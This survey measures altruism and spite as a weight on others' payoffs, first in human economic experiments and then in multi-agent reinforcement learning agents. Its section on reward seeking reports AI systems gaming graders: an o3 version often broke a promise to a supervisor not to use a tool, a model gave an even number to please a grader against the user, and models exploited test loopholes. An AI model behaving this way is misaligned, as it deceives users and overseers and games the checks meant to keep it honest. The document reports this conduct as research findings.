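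The ordinary dictator game distinguishes between the models. Average giving is typically around 20 per cent, and many individuals choose amounts between nothing and everything, so the average is not just a mixture of people who give all and people who give nothing. Andreoni and Miller varied the exchange rate between the two players' payoffs and found that nearly all subjects chose consistently enough for some utility function to describe their choices. Fehr and Schmidt report that almost half of these subjects behaved selfishly, about 30 per cent equalised payoffs and about 20 per cent acted as if they maximised a weighted sum. Only the last group fits a linear weight above zero. However, the curved function cannot describe spite, and in a separate experiment 23 per cent of Andreoni and Miller's subjects reduced the payoff of someone better off than themselves.

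### Reciprocity towards intentions

Matthew Rabin's 1993 model makes utility depend on what players believe about each other's intentions:

utility = own payoff + c × (other's believed kindness to me) × (my kindness to the other)

A player is kind when they give the other player more than the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs they could give, and unkind when they give less. Kindness counts as positive and unkindness as negative, so the product of the two players' values is positive when both are kind or both are unkind. Players therefore gain by treating the other player the way they think that player is treating them. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher later combined this idea with a dislike of inequality.

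The best-known evidence that people respond to intentions comes from an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, described in *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024). Responders refused a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves 44 per cent of the time when the proposer could have offered 5 each, but only 18 per cent of the time when the proposer had no alternative. Models based only on the final payoffs cannot explain the difference. Levine's model can, because responders can infer a spiteful disposition when the proposer passes up an even split, but not when the offer is forced.

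To separate intentions from dispositions, an experimenter needs subjects to respond to someone who has treated a third person badly. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler had people split $20 either evenly or 18 to 2. Another subject then chose between two outcomes. In the first, the chooser and an uneven splitter got $6 each and an even splitter got nothing. In the second, the chooser and the even splitter got $5 each and the uneven splitter got nothing. According to Charness and Rabin, 74 per cent chose the second outcome, giving up a dollar. Neither splitter had been kind or unkind to the chooser, so Rabin's formula does not explain this choice. If the even splitter is an altruist and the uneven splitter is spiteful, all three of Levine's types would give up the dollar.

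Both models fit people's responses to kind treatment less well. In one of Charness and Rabin's games, the first player could take 800 units and leave the second with nothing. If the first player passed this up, the second could again sacrifice 25 units to raise the first player's payoff from 400 to 750. Only 38 per cent did so, compared with about half when the first player had made no move. When the first player had instead passed up an outcome that gave each of them 550, the share fell to about 10 per cent. Bad treatment reduced people's generosity much more than good treatment increased it. In Levine's formula, however, a rise or an equal fall in the other player's disposition shifts the weight by the same amount.

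### The wish to be ahead

Competitive people want to do better than others, however they have been treated. Charness and Rabin write this as

utility = own payoff − θ × average of the others' payoffs

with θ between 0 and 1. In a two-player game this is the same as a constant β of −θ, so no choice can distinguish a competitive person from a spiteful one whose weight never changes. The difference appears in groups. Suppose someone can pay $1 to make one other person lose $3. With a θ of 0.6, this is worth $1.80 in a pair, so a competitive player pays. In a group of four the others' average falls by only $1, which is worth 60 cents, so the same player refuses. Levine's spiteful type, with a weight of −0.69 on each stranger, pays in both cases.

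### Rotemberg's objection

Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, objects that Levine's estimates imply that most people are nasty, with 72 per cent willing to give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar and 20 per cent willing to give up over 95 cents.

Both figures are too high, since Levine's formula gives 22 cents for the normal type and 69 cents for the spiteful type. Without the division by 1 + λ (1.45), the formula would give 31 and 99 cents, which suggests that Rotemberg left out the division.

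The objection still holds after the correction. Rotemberg argues that so much ill will should lead to massive vandalism, given how limited law enforcement is. A vandal loses very little by breaking a window, while the owner loses a lot, so a weight of −0.22 would be more than enough to motivate it. Levine's estimates also fail to account for a good deal of kindness. Rotemberg cites a later version of Charness and Rabin's study, in which 73 per cent of subjects gave up 100 units so that someone else could gain 400, which none of Levine's types would do for a stranger.

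Levine's formula needs this background spite because a greedy demand can lower a player's weight only so far. Suppose a mildly kind responder (disposition 0.1) faces the most spiteful possible proposer (disposition −1). The responder will refuse $3 out of $10 only if their weight is below −3/7, which requires a λ above 0.925. At Levine's estimate of 0.45, people will refuse such offers only if they are already spiteful.

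In Rotemberg's alternative, the weight jumps. A responder with mild altruism a also has a threshold t, the least altruism acceptable in other people:

β = a, unless the other player has shown altruism below t

β = −1, once the other player has done so

In Rotemberg's model, people give strangers the benefit of the doubt, so they are mildly kind until someone provokes them. An angry responder in the ultimatum game will pay up to a dollar to take a dollar from the proposer, and so refuses any offer below half of the money. In Rotemberg's main example, the least kindness that people accept from others is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so nobody demands much.

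This account needs further assumptions to fit the data. If proposers' altruism had the same distribution as the thresholds, only about 12 per cent would offer an even split, but in experiments between 28 and 50 per cent do. Rotemberg therefore supposes that many people are more altruistic than they require others to be. He explains why some proposers make stingy offers, which earn them less on average, by a taste for gambling. Fehr and Schmidt, reviewing an earlier version, object that the model explains dictator games only by adding an ad hoc penalty for appearing too selfish.

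The size of the jump is also uncertain. In Charness and Rabin's experiment, only 6 of 58 subjects refused a split of 200 units for themselves and 800 for the other player after that player had passed up an even split. Falk and colleagues found that 44 per cent refused in nearly the same situation.

### Paying to harm someone who has done nothing

The predictions of Levine's and Rotemberg's models differ most clearly when nobody has provoked anyone. Several experiments let people reduce a stranger's payoff in that situation, and the table compares the results with what Levine's estimates imply. The price is what the chooser gives up for each unit the other person loses. Under Levine's estimates, only the spiteful type should pay at a price of 0.25, but the normal type should also choose harm when it is free.

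| Experiment | Price | Chooser's position | Chose harm | Levine's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues: refuse a forced split of 8 and 2 | 0.25 | Behind | 18% | 20% |
| Kritikos and Bolle: nothing for either instead of 4 and 1 | 0.25 | Behind | 12% | 20% |
| Charness and Rabin: nothing for either instead of 800 and 200 | 0.25 | Behind | 0% | 20% |
| Offerman: after a random move that hurt the chooser | 0.25 | Behind | 17% | 20% |
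| Offerman: after a random move that helped the chooser | 0.25 | Ahead | 0% | 20% |
| Charness and Grosskopf: 400 instead of 600 for the other, 600 for oneself | 0 | Level | 11% | 72% |

The results in the first four rows are not far from Levine's estimate that a fifth of people are spiteful, except for Charness and Rabin's. None of their 36 subjects made the spiteful choice, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 3,000 if a fifth of people would make it. Theo Offerman's percentages come from groups of only 12.

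In all four of these rows, however, the chooser was behind, so a dislike of being behind would explain the harm just as well as general spite would. When choosers were ahead or level, harm was rare. Charness and Grosskopf also let 108 people with a fixed payoff of 600 set a stranger's payoff anywhere between 300 and 1,200. Under Levine's estimates, 72 per cent would choose 300, but 74 per cent chose 1,200 and only 8 per cent chose less than 600. This is strong evidence against his normal type, which makes up half of the population in his estimates.

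Experiments designed to provoke destruction have found much more of it. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let subjects destroy one another's winnings at prices between 2 and 25 per cent of the amount destroyed, and most did. Levine's estimates imply roughly this result for the lower prices, but the winnings were unequal, partly because the experimenters had given some subjects an arbitrary advantage. Subjects could also expect others to destroy their winnings, and so retaliate in advance.

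In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh removed the inequality by giving two players equal endowments. Each could destroy the other's money at little or no cost to themselves. Players did so in fewer than a tenth of decisions when both could see who was responsible, but in almost 40 per cent when random losses could hide it. Some people evidently will harm a stranger who is no richer than they are, but how many do so depends heavily on whether the victim can tell. A fixed weight on a stranger's money cannot explain this difference.

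Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter studied harm aimed at generous people in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In 16 cities, groups of four played a public-goods game in which each member could pay one token to take three from another. Some players punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had. Levine's spiteful type would do this, since its weight on a known altruist is −0.53 and the punishment is worthwhile for any weight below −1/3. But such antisocial punishment was rare in some cities, such as Boston, and common in others, such as Athens and Muscat. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, so some of the punishment may have been revenge for earlier punishment.

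Across these experiments, the share of people who harm an innocent stranger ranges from none to well over a fifth, depending on who is ahead, whether the victim can identify them and where they live. The results therefore don't support the claim that a fixed fifth of people are spiteful.

### Types of people and how stable they are

Another approach is to give each person many choices and look for patterns. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had 174 Swiss students make 117 choices between two divisions of money, then repeat them three months later. The choices varied in how much it cost to help or harm the other player, who was ahead, and whether the other player had just been kind or unkind. After dropping 14 students whose choices were too inconsistent, they sorted the rest into types using a statistical method that doesn't require defining the types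 in advance.

Three types described the students best. The table shows how much each type would pay to change the other player's payoff by a dollar when nobody had been kind or unkind.

| Type | Share of students | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents to help | 19 cents to help |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents to help | 7 cents to help |
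| Averse to being behind | About 10% | Nothing significant | 78 cents to harm |

The third type is about as hostile as Levine's spiteful one, but it is half as common and is hostile only towards people who are better off. No purely selfish type appeared, although simulations showed that the method would have found one. Whether people had been treated kindly or unkindly affected their choices less than who was ahead.

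After three months, 121 of the 160 remaining students (76 per cent) were still in the same type. The hostile type was the least stable, and only 56.5 per cent of its members in the second session had belonged to it in the first.

Bruhin and colleagues then used the types to predict behaviour in a new game, in which a player whom someone had trusted could return money at varying cost. Personality, cognitive ability and demographic measures explained 5.9 per cent of the variation in choices. Adding predictions based on the three types raised this to 34.9 per cent, and using a separate estimate for every student raised it only to 37.4 per cent. Social preferences therefore carry over from one game to another. But the students who were averse to being behind also returned money when it was fairly cheap, which their estimated preferences could not explain.

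Students, however, are more often purely selfish than other people. Fehr and Charness collected studies that classify people by whether they help or harm others when ahead and when behind. Purely selfish people made up 29 to 58 per cent of the student samples and 5 to 20 per cent of the broad population samples. Inequality-averse people made up 7 to 12 per cent of students and 23 to 68 per cent of the broad population. Few people in either group were envious or spiteful (2 to 10 per cent of students and 8 to 14 per cent of the broad population). Fehr and Charness conclude that altruism and inequality aversion are the most common patterns and that purely selfish people are a minority.

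### What survives of Levine's account

Levine was right that people differ, that the differences last, and that a hostile minority can affect what everyone else does. If some responders refuse low offers, even selfish proposers have a reason to offer more. People also punish those who have been stingy to someone else, which supports Levine's idea that people respond to the kind of person they are dealing with.

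Levine's estimates of how people feel about strangers have not held up, and the ultimatum game helps to explain why. Any demand above $5 would leave the responder with less than the proposer, and it also comes from someone who has just asked for more than half. Levine attributed the resulting hostility partly to the responder's general disposition, and so concluded that most people are spiteful towards strangers.

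Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi surveyed 297 estimates from 41 articles, and their survey makes it possible to separate these influences. Fehr and Charness report its averages, which convert to the following values of β.

| Kind of game | β when behind | β when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator games | −0.21 | 0.63 |
| Games in which both players act | −0.42 | 0.27 |

The values for people who are behind almost match those of Levine's normal player, which are −0.22 towards a stranger and −0.43 towards a greedy proposer. But the average person who is ahead has a clearly positive weight, which Levine's normal player never has. An experimenter who fitted a single β to these people would find spite or altruism depending on whether the game put them ahead or behind.

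## What reinforcement learning assumes about self-interest

Economists had to measure how selfish people are, but researchers who train agents in games often assume selfishness, because the standard method trains each agent to raise its own score. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call their agents "self-interested independent learning agents".

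Describing a trained agent as self-interested assumes that its reward is its own payoff, that training finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, and that the agent keeps pursuing its payoff in situations unlike those it trained in. Any of these assumptions can be false, and each failure affects what a fitted altruism or spite weight means.

### How an agent learns among other agents

At each step of a training game, an agent receives an observation, such as the part of a map around it, and a neural network turns this into a probability for each available action. All the agents act, the game moves to a new state, and each agent receives a reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. In the experiments by McKee and colleagues, each game lasted 1,000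 steps, and 100 games ran at once, each with five agents drawn from a population of 30.

Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the quantity that training tries to increase is

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after, and so on

Q-learning, another common method, keeps an estimate of this total for each action. After each action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next step. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally explores by choosing at random.

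In these calculations, the other agents are part of the environment, and their payoffs count only if a designer adds them to the reward. But the other agents are learning too, so an action that earns a high reward early in training may earn a low one later.

### The reward is a design choice

Reinforcement learning does not require an agent's reward to be its own payoff. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used one algorithm with two rewards in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. The average return was about 0 when each agent's reward was its own payoff, and about 970 when it was the group's total. The algorithm was raising reward in both cases, so we can't infer from the fact that agents maximise reward whether they are selfish about payoffs. A designer could also subtract rivals' payoffs from an agent's reward, or keep only the top-ranked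 agents, which favours beating others even if no formula includes the others' payoffs.

Even a designer who wants selfish agents may not train them on raw payoffs. Developers often rescale rewards, or clip them to a range such as −1 to 1, so that a few very large values don't dominate learning. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but scaling each agent's payoffs separately can change the weight that an agent's reward places on its partner's payoff. Suppose an agent's payoffs typically vary by 10 points and its partner's by 1. A developer divides each agent's payoffs by their typical variation, then adds half of the partner's result to the agent's reward. A point for the partner now adds 1/2 to that reward, while a point for the agent adds only 1/10, so the weight measured in points is 5 rather than the 1/2 the developer set.

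Clipping distorts a weight by a different amount for each event. If a developer clipped payoffs to between −1 and 1 in the games that McKee and colleagues used, the 50 points that the beam takes from its target would count as only 1, the same as the shooter loses by firing. An agent with a built-in weight of −1/2 on the target's clipped payoff would lose 1 and gain 1/2 by firing, so it would not fire. An observer who knew only the raw points would conclude that the agent's weight was at least −0.02, the threshold for firing on raw payoffs, and would miss the built-in spite.

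With clipping, a selfish agent can also lower its own payoff by maximising its own reward. It would accept a hit from the beam to reach two apples, because its clipped rewards would add up to 1, even though its payoff would be −48.

### Learners that miss the selfish optimum

Even if the reward equals the agent's own payoff, training may not find the behaviour that earns the most. The best behaviour depends on what the other agents do, so the strongest guarantee is usually that training reaches an equilibrium, and often even that is not guaranteed. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, provably reaches a Nash equilibrium in games like chess, where players see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss. In mixed-motive games it may cycle through strategies instead.

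*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that simple Q-learners can cooperate much of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting always gives a higher reward in a single round. The agents learn separately and have no memory of earlier rounds, so they cannot reward cooperation or punish defection.

The earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can illustrate the mechanism if we ignore future rounds. While both agents cooperate, each one's estimate for cooperating stays near 3. Occasional experiments with defecting yield 5, so the estimate for defecting rises until one agent switches. The other then gets 0 for cooperating and soon switches too. Joint defection yields only 1, which lowers the estimate for defecting. Neither agent now cooperates often enough to learn that cooperating with a defector yields 0, so the estimate for cooperating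 stays too high and both go back to cooperating.

These agents cooperate because they have made correlated errors. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the cooperation disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, even though the payoffs and rewards stay the same. An observer who wrongly assumed that the agents had mastered the game would need a β of at least 2/3 to explain why they cooperate with a cooperator.

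Language models can also fail to find good strategies. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on random zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and rewarded it for proposing strategies close to an equilibrium. The training games had only two or three actions per player. Averaged over three training runs, the model's first answer was close enough to an equilibrium in 77 per cent of two-action games and 7 per cent of seven-action games.

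Altruism cannot explain these errors. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's utility is (1 − β) times its own payoff, so the same strategies are optimal for every weight below 1. An experimenter could use such games to check an agent's competence before fitting a weight to its choices in a social dilemma.

### One network in every seat

Researchers often speed up training by giving all the agents the same network, a practice known as parameter sharing. Whether these copies act in their common interest depends on how the algorithm calculates its updates.

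Suppose one network plays both seats of the same prisoner's dilemma and cooperates with probability p. If the other player cooperates with probability q, the network's expected payoff in the first seat is

V = 1 − p + 4q − pq

The usual update uses the rate at which V changes with p while q stays fixed. This rate is −(1 + q), which is always negative, so training pushes the network towards defection. The network also plays the second seat, so q falls as well, but the calculation leaves this out. If the update instead changed p and q together, V would become 1 + 3p − p², which rises all the way to p = 1, so training would push the same network towards cooperation.

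Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) prove in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* that each update under ordinary parameter sharing is, on average, the same as picking one agent at random and improving its own reward while the others keep the current network. In games that meet a further condition, this leads to a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which all the agents might still gain by changing together. The Clean Up agents, for example, shared a network but still earned almost nothing when each was trained on its own payoff.

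In a symmetric game, changing the policy in both seats together amounts to training on the team's total payoff, because the two seats have the same expected payoff. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves that, in symmetric games, the gradient of its self-play method is equivalent to that of self-play with reward sharing. Such a method in effect gives the other player's payoff a weight of 1, even if the reward function includes only the agent's own payoff.

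In a zero-sum game the team's total reward is always zero, so training a network on that total teaches it nothing. Nie and colleagues show how this can happen by accident with GRPO, a method that scores each of a language model's answers relative to a group of answers. If the same answer is used for both sides and both scores go into one group, a gain of 1 for one side comes with a loss of 1 for the other, so their contributions to the update cancel exactly.

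Agents that share all their network parameters also cannot learn different policies unless their observations include a signal that identifies each agent (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020, *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). In the Chicken game that a β of 1/2 produces, for example, two copies with identical observations cannot settle on one cooperating while the other defects, so the only equilibrium they can reach is the one in which both randomise.

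Sharing a network can affect cooperation even when rewards stay the same. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026), 900 agents on a grid played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. All used one network, and each agent's reward was its own average payoff. Cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more, especially when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. Dividing the agents among ten networks reduced the problem, and so did giving the network information about training progress. Weng and Lee conclude that the shared network failed to keep cooperative and uncooperative behaviour distinct. A weight fitted to these agents would depend on how much they had explored in training, which has nothing to do with regard for their neighbours.

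Copies of a selfish agent may also cooperate because doing so increases their own reward. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) studies a Q-learner that plays both sides and remembers the previous round. It starts by always defecting. If its initial estimates are optimistic enough and it learns slowly enough, it provably moves to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same choice and defects after rounds in which their choices differed.

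If a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, this strategy is an equilibrium for selfish players who value the future enough. A player who defects against it gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round, when both defect, so defecting lowers the player's discounted return if γ is above 1/2. If a lone defector gets 5, the immediate gain is 2, and no γ below 1 is high enough to deter defection. An observer who treated each round as a separate game would mistake this selfish strategy for altruism.

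### Reward and the learned goal

Even if the reward is the agent's own payoff and training has found the best possible behaviour, the agent may not have its payoff as a goal. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, but what the network learns need not refer to reward. An agent rewarded for collecting apples can learn to spot apples and move towards them without representing the points they bring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the researcher Alex Turner for the point that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal concept of it.

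Selecting agents for high reward does not guarantee that they will pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies it. Højmark and colleagues give the example of an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a level. It learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

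In a new game, a misgeneralised goal could look like altruism or spite. For example, an agent might have learned to collect apples without having any attitude to its neighbour. Suppose an experimenter moves it to a game in which each apple takes 0.1 points from the collector and gives the neighbour 1 point. If the agent keeps collecting, its choices fit a β of at least 0.1. If each apple instead takes 0.1 points from the collector and 1 point from the neighbour, the same habit fits a β of −0.1 or lower.

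In some training games, two players always receive the same payoff. If each player puts weight β on the other's payoff, its utility is (1 + β) times its own payoff, so every weight above −1 leads to the same behaviour. Training only on such games does not favour selfishness over altruism, and only an agent's choices in other games can show which it has developed.

### Whether broad training produces reward seeking

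An agent trained on one game can succeed by pursuing one kind of object, such as apples, but a model trained on thousands of different tasks has no single object to pursue. Its rewards all come from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Højmark and colleagues argue that broad training therefore favours tracking what the grader rewards. Language models have also learned about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so this later training can strengthen reasoning they are already capable of. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward seeking is a simple goal that requires no extra instrumental reasoning.

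Watching a model cannot settle the question, because while the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves like one that pursues the intended goal. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader preferred one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whose preferences the model follows.

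The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not complete its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9 per cent of the time. An early version broke the promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

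The late version also sided with the grader more often on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's preferences in conflicts between other parties changed much less during training, so it was not simply becoming more responsive to everyone's wishes. But the shift toward the grader was uneven, with mixed evidence on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

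*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four games with loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. Such exploits are limited evidence of reward seeking, because a model can learn a narrow trick, such as marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without considering what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues' method measures the broader tendency to seek reward more directly. Its results roughly tracked how strongly two models had learned to exploit loopholes, with the average shift towards the grader's preference rising from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

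*Physics of RL* argues that reward seeking always helps a model during reinforcement learning but need not develop, even in extremely long training runs. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from coding tasks. They cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. Still, they are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes will earn reward.

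A trained model that seeks reward isn't necessarily selfish about payoffs. It would play as if β were 1 if it believed that the grader scored the group's total, and as if β were −1 if it believed that the grader scored its lead over a single opponent. A β fitted to its choices would describe its beliefs about the grader and change with them.

### Acting for someone else

A language model that bargains for a user has no payoff of its own, because the user keeps the money. Banchio and Mantegazza similarly describe a player, Alice, who delegates her decisions to a learning algorithm that tries to maximise her utility. Calling such an algorithm "selfish" can only mean that it pursues only Alice's interests or the points assigned to her. β is then the weight it puts on a unit of the other side's payoff, relative to a unit of hers.

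Representing a person faithfully can differ from maximizing that person's payoff. If Alice would give up to 50 cents for a business partner to gain a dollar, an agent that represents her faithfully should put a weight β of 1/2 on the partner's payoff. With a β of 0, the agent would take money for Alice that she would rather leave to her partner.

An experimenter may instead tell a language model that it earns the points itself. Those points normally have no effect on its parameters, and the model cannot spend them. If it maximises them, it is playing the role the prompt gave it, so its choices are weak evidence of what it would do for a real user.

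A model can try to please the grader instead of the user. In a transcript from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 research, a user asks for a random odd number while a stray block of text describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model returns 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, but they also found it hard to train a model to put users first. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On three of four sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly more. Højmark and colleagues think this was partly because the original model already favoured the grader, and partly because this version had learned its role least well.

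A model that keeps every point for its client may be serving the client's wishes, maximising points or doing what it thinks a grader would reward. The fitted β is 0 in all three cases. An experimenter can distinguish the first two by changing the client's stated wishes while keeping the payoffs fixed. Detecting the third requires changing what the model believes the grader rewards.

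## Agents whose reward includes other agents' payoffs

When designers add other agents' payoffs to an agent's reward, they set the exact weight on those payoffs but don't know in advance how well its size predicts what the agent does after training. Agents with larger weights usually cooperate more, but cooperation often jumps suddenly at a weight that depends on the game and the learning algorithm. Increasing the weight beyond that point can leave the group worse off.

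### Pong from spite to altruism

In an early example, *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. An agent that missed the ball always received a reward of −1. The researchers varied the other agent's reward from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, which penalises both agents for every lost ball.

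If we count a missed ball as a payoff of −1 and everything else as 0, an agent's reward for putting the ball past its opponent is −β. Ordinary Pong then has β = −1, and the version with the shared penalty has β = 1. The table shows how many times the agents hit the ball per point after training.

| β | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
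| Hits per point | 7.2 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 410 | 655 |

Raising the weight β from 0 to 0.5 added two hits per point, and raising it to 0.75 added about 400. At the two highest weights, the agents sometimes moved to the edge of the field and hit the ball straight back and forth almost endlessly. They still missed in other rallies, so the number of hits varied enormously. Tampuu and colleagues suspect that a more accurate form of Q-learning would have produced cooperation at lower weights. If so, the jump is due partly to the algorithm and not only to the reward.

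The sign of β is also hard to infer from the number of hits, which is similar at −0.5 and 0.5. The time agents take to serve is more informative. Agents with a negative β learned to restart play quickly because they could gain by scoring. At a β of 0 or more, further play could only bring penalties, so the agents learned not to serve.

These values of β depend on what we count as the payoff. If we used Pong's ordinary score of +1 and −1, the game would be zero-sum, and no value of β could make both agents lose together.

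### Guilt and envy

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents the dislike of unequal payoffs that Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people. The paper calls the dislike of being ahead "guilt" and the dislike of being behind "envy". Groups of five agents played two games, Clean Up and Harvest. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby and never regrow once an area is bare. In both games, agents could fire a penalty beam that took far more reward from the target than from the shooter.

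Agents collect apples at different times, so each agent compares running totals of payoffs, and these totals fade over time. This makes the coefficients hard to interpret. The best results came with an envy coefficient of 5 and a guilt coefficient of 0.05. In a one-off game between two players, that much guilt would give a β of only about 0.05 when ahead. But an apple stays in the running total, so an agent that remains ahead is penalised for it again at every step. If the total fades by 5 per cent a step, these penalties add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1 times the apple's reward, which cancels the gain from eating it.

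In Clean Up, guilt led agents to cooperate but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned the river consistently. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could make the group harvest sustainably by firing penalties at agents that took too much. These penalties cost the group much of its payoff. An agent hostile to anyone ahead of it can therefore produce the restraint we might expect from altruists.

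Hughes and colleagues also tried simpler games, modelled on the dictator game, in which an agent could press a button to move or remove apples. As expected from their built-in preferences, guilty agents gave away their own apples, and envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples without gaining anything.

In Clean Up and Harvest, the guilt or envy signal stopped helping when the researchers delayed it. The signal normally arrives as soon as an agent takes too much, long before the apples run out, which makes the consequences of overeating easier to learn. We therefore can't attribute the cooperation only to a change in what the agents were rewarded for.

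### A target angle instead of a weight

McKee and colleagues gave each agent a preferred division of payoffs, which they expressed as an angle:

angle = arctan(others' average payoff / own payoff)

reward = own payoff − w × |target angle − angle|

An agent with a target of 0° prefers to have everything itself, one with 45° prefers equal payoffs, and one with 90° prefers everything to go to the others. The constant w sets how much the target matters. The researchers set w to 0.2 for HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, and 0.1 for Clean Up, because these values gave altruists the highest total payoffs in trial runs.

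The angle depends only on the ratio between payoffs, so a target angle is not a linear weight. The angle is 45° whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 10, so an agent with a 45° target has no social reason to prefer that the others earn 10. If the others earn more than the agent, its reward rises when their payoffs fall.

A 90° agent always gains when the others earn more, but the equivalent weight changes during the game. For example, if w is 0.2, angles are in radians, all agents have earned the same amount and we ignore the smoothing of payoffs over time, the equivalent weight on the others' average payoff is 0.02 when each agent has earned 5, 0.11 when each has earned 1, and 1 when each has earned 0.2.

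The 30-agent populations were either uniform, with the same target for every agent, or mixed, with targets that varied around an average. The table shows the group's average total payoff and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent gets everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
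| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Raising the target from 0° to 45° changed total payoffs very little. In HarvestPatch, the 45° agents had almost equal payoffs but earned only slightly more than the selfish agents. This is possible because agents meet a 45° target whenever their payoffs are equal, even if those payoffs are low.

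The altruists earned far more in total, but most of it went to a few agents. Most of the altruists did the work that kept the apples growing. They all preferred to leave the apples to others, but someone had to eat them, so a minority specialised in collecting them, contrary to their own targets.

Mixed populations with an average target of 75° earned less than the altruists in HarvestPatch but more than three times as much in Clean Up, and their rewards were more equal in both games. McKee and colleagues credit the diversity of targets for these advantages. The totals are weak evidence for this because there was no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differed from the altruists in both average target and diversity. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, the mixed populations earned only slightly more than the uniform ones, and the difference was small compared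 with the variation between populations.

In the one mixed population examined for each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and more often spared the last apple in a patch. But the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. The targets predicted which agents would be more generous better than they predicted how generous each agent would be.

### Converting other settings to β

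Other designs do use a linear weight but report it as a different number. One is reward exchange, which Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) analyse. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others:

reward = s × own payoff + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' payoffs

Dividing by s doesn't change which behaviour is best, and it shows that

β = (1 − s) / ((n − 1) × s)

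When s is 1/n, β is 1 and every agent is working for the group's total.

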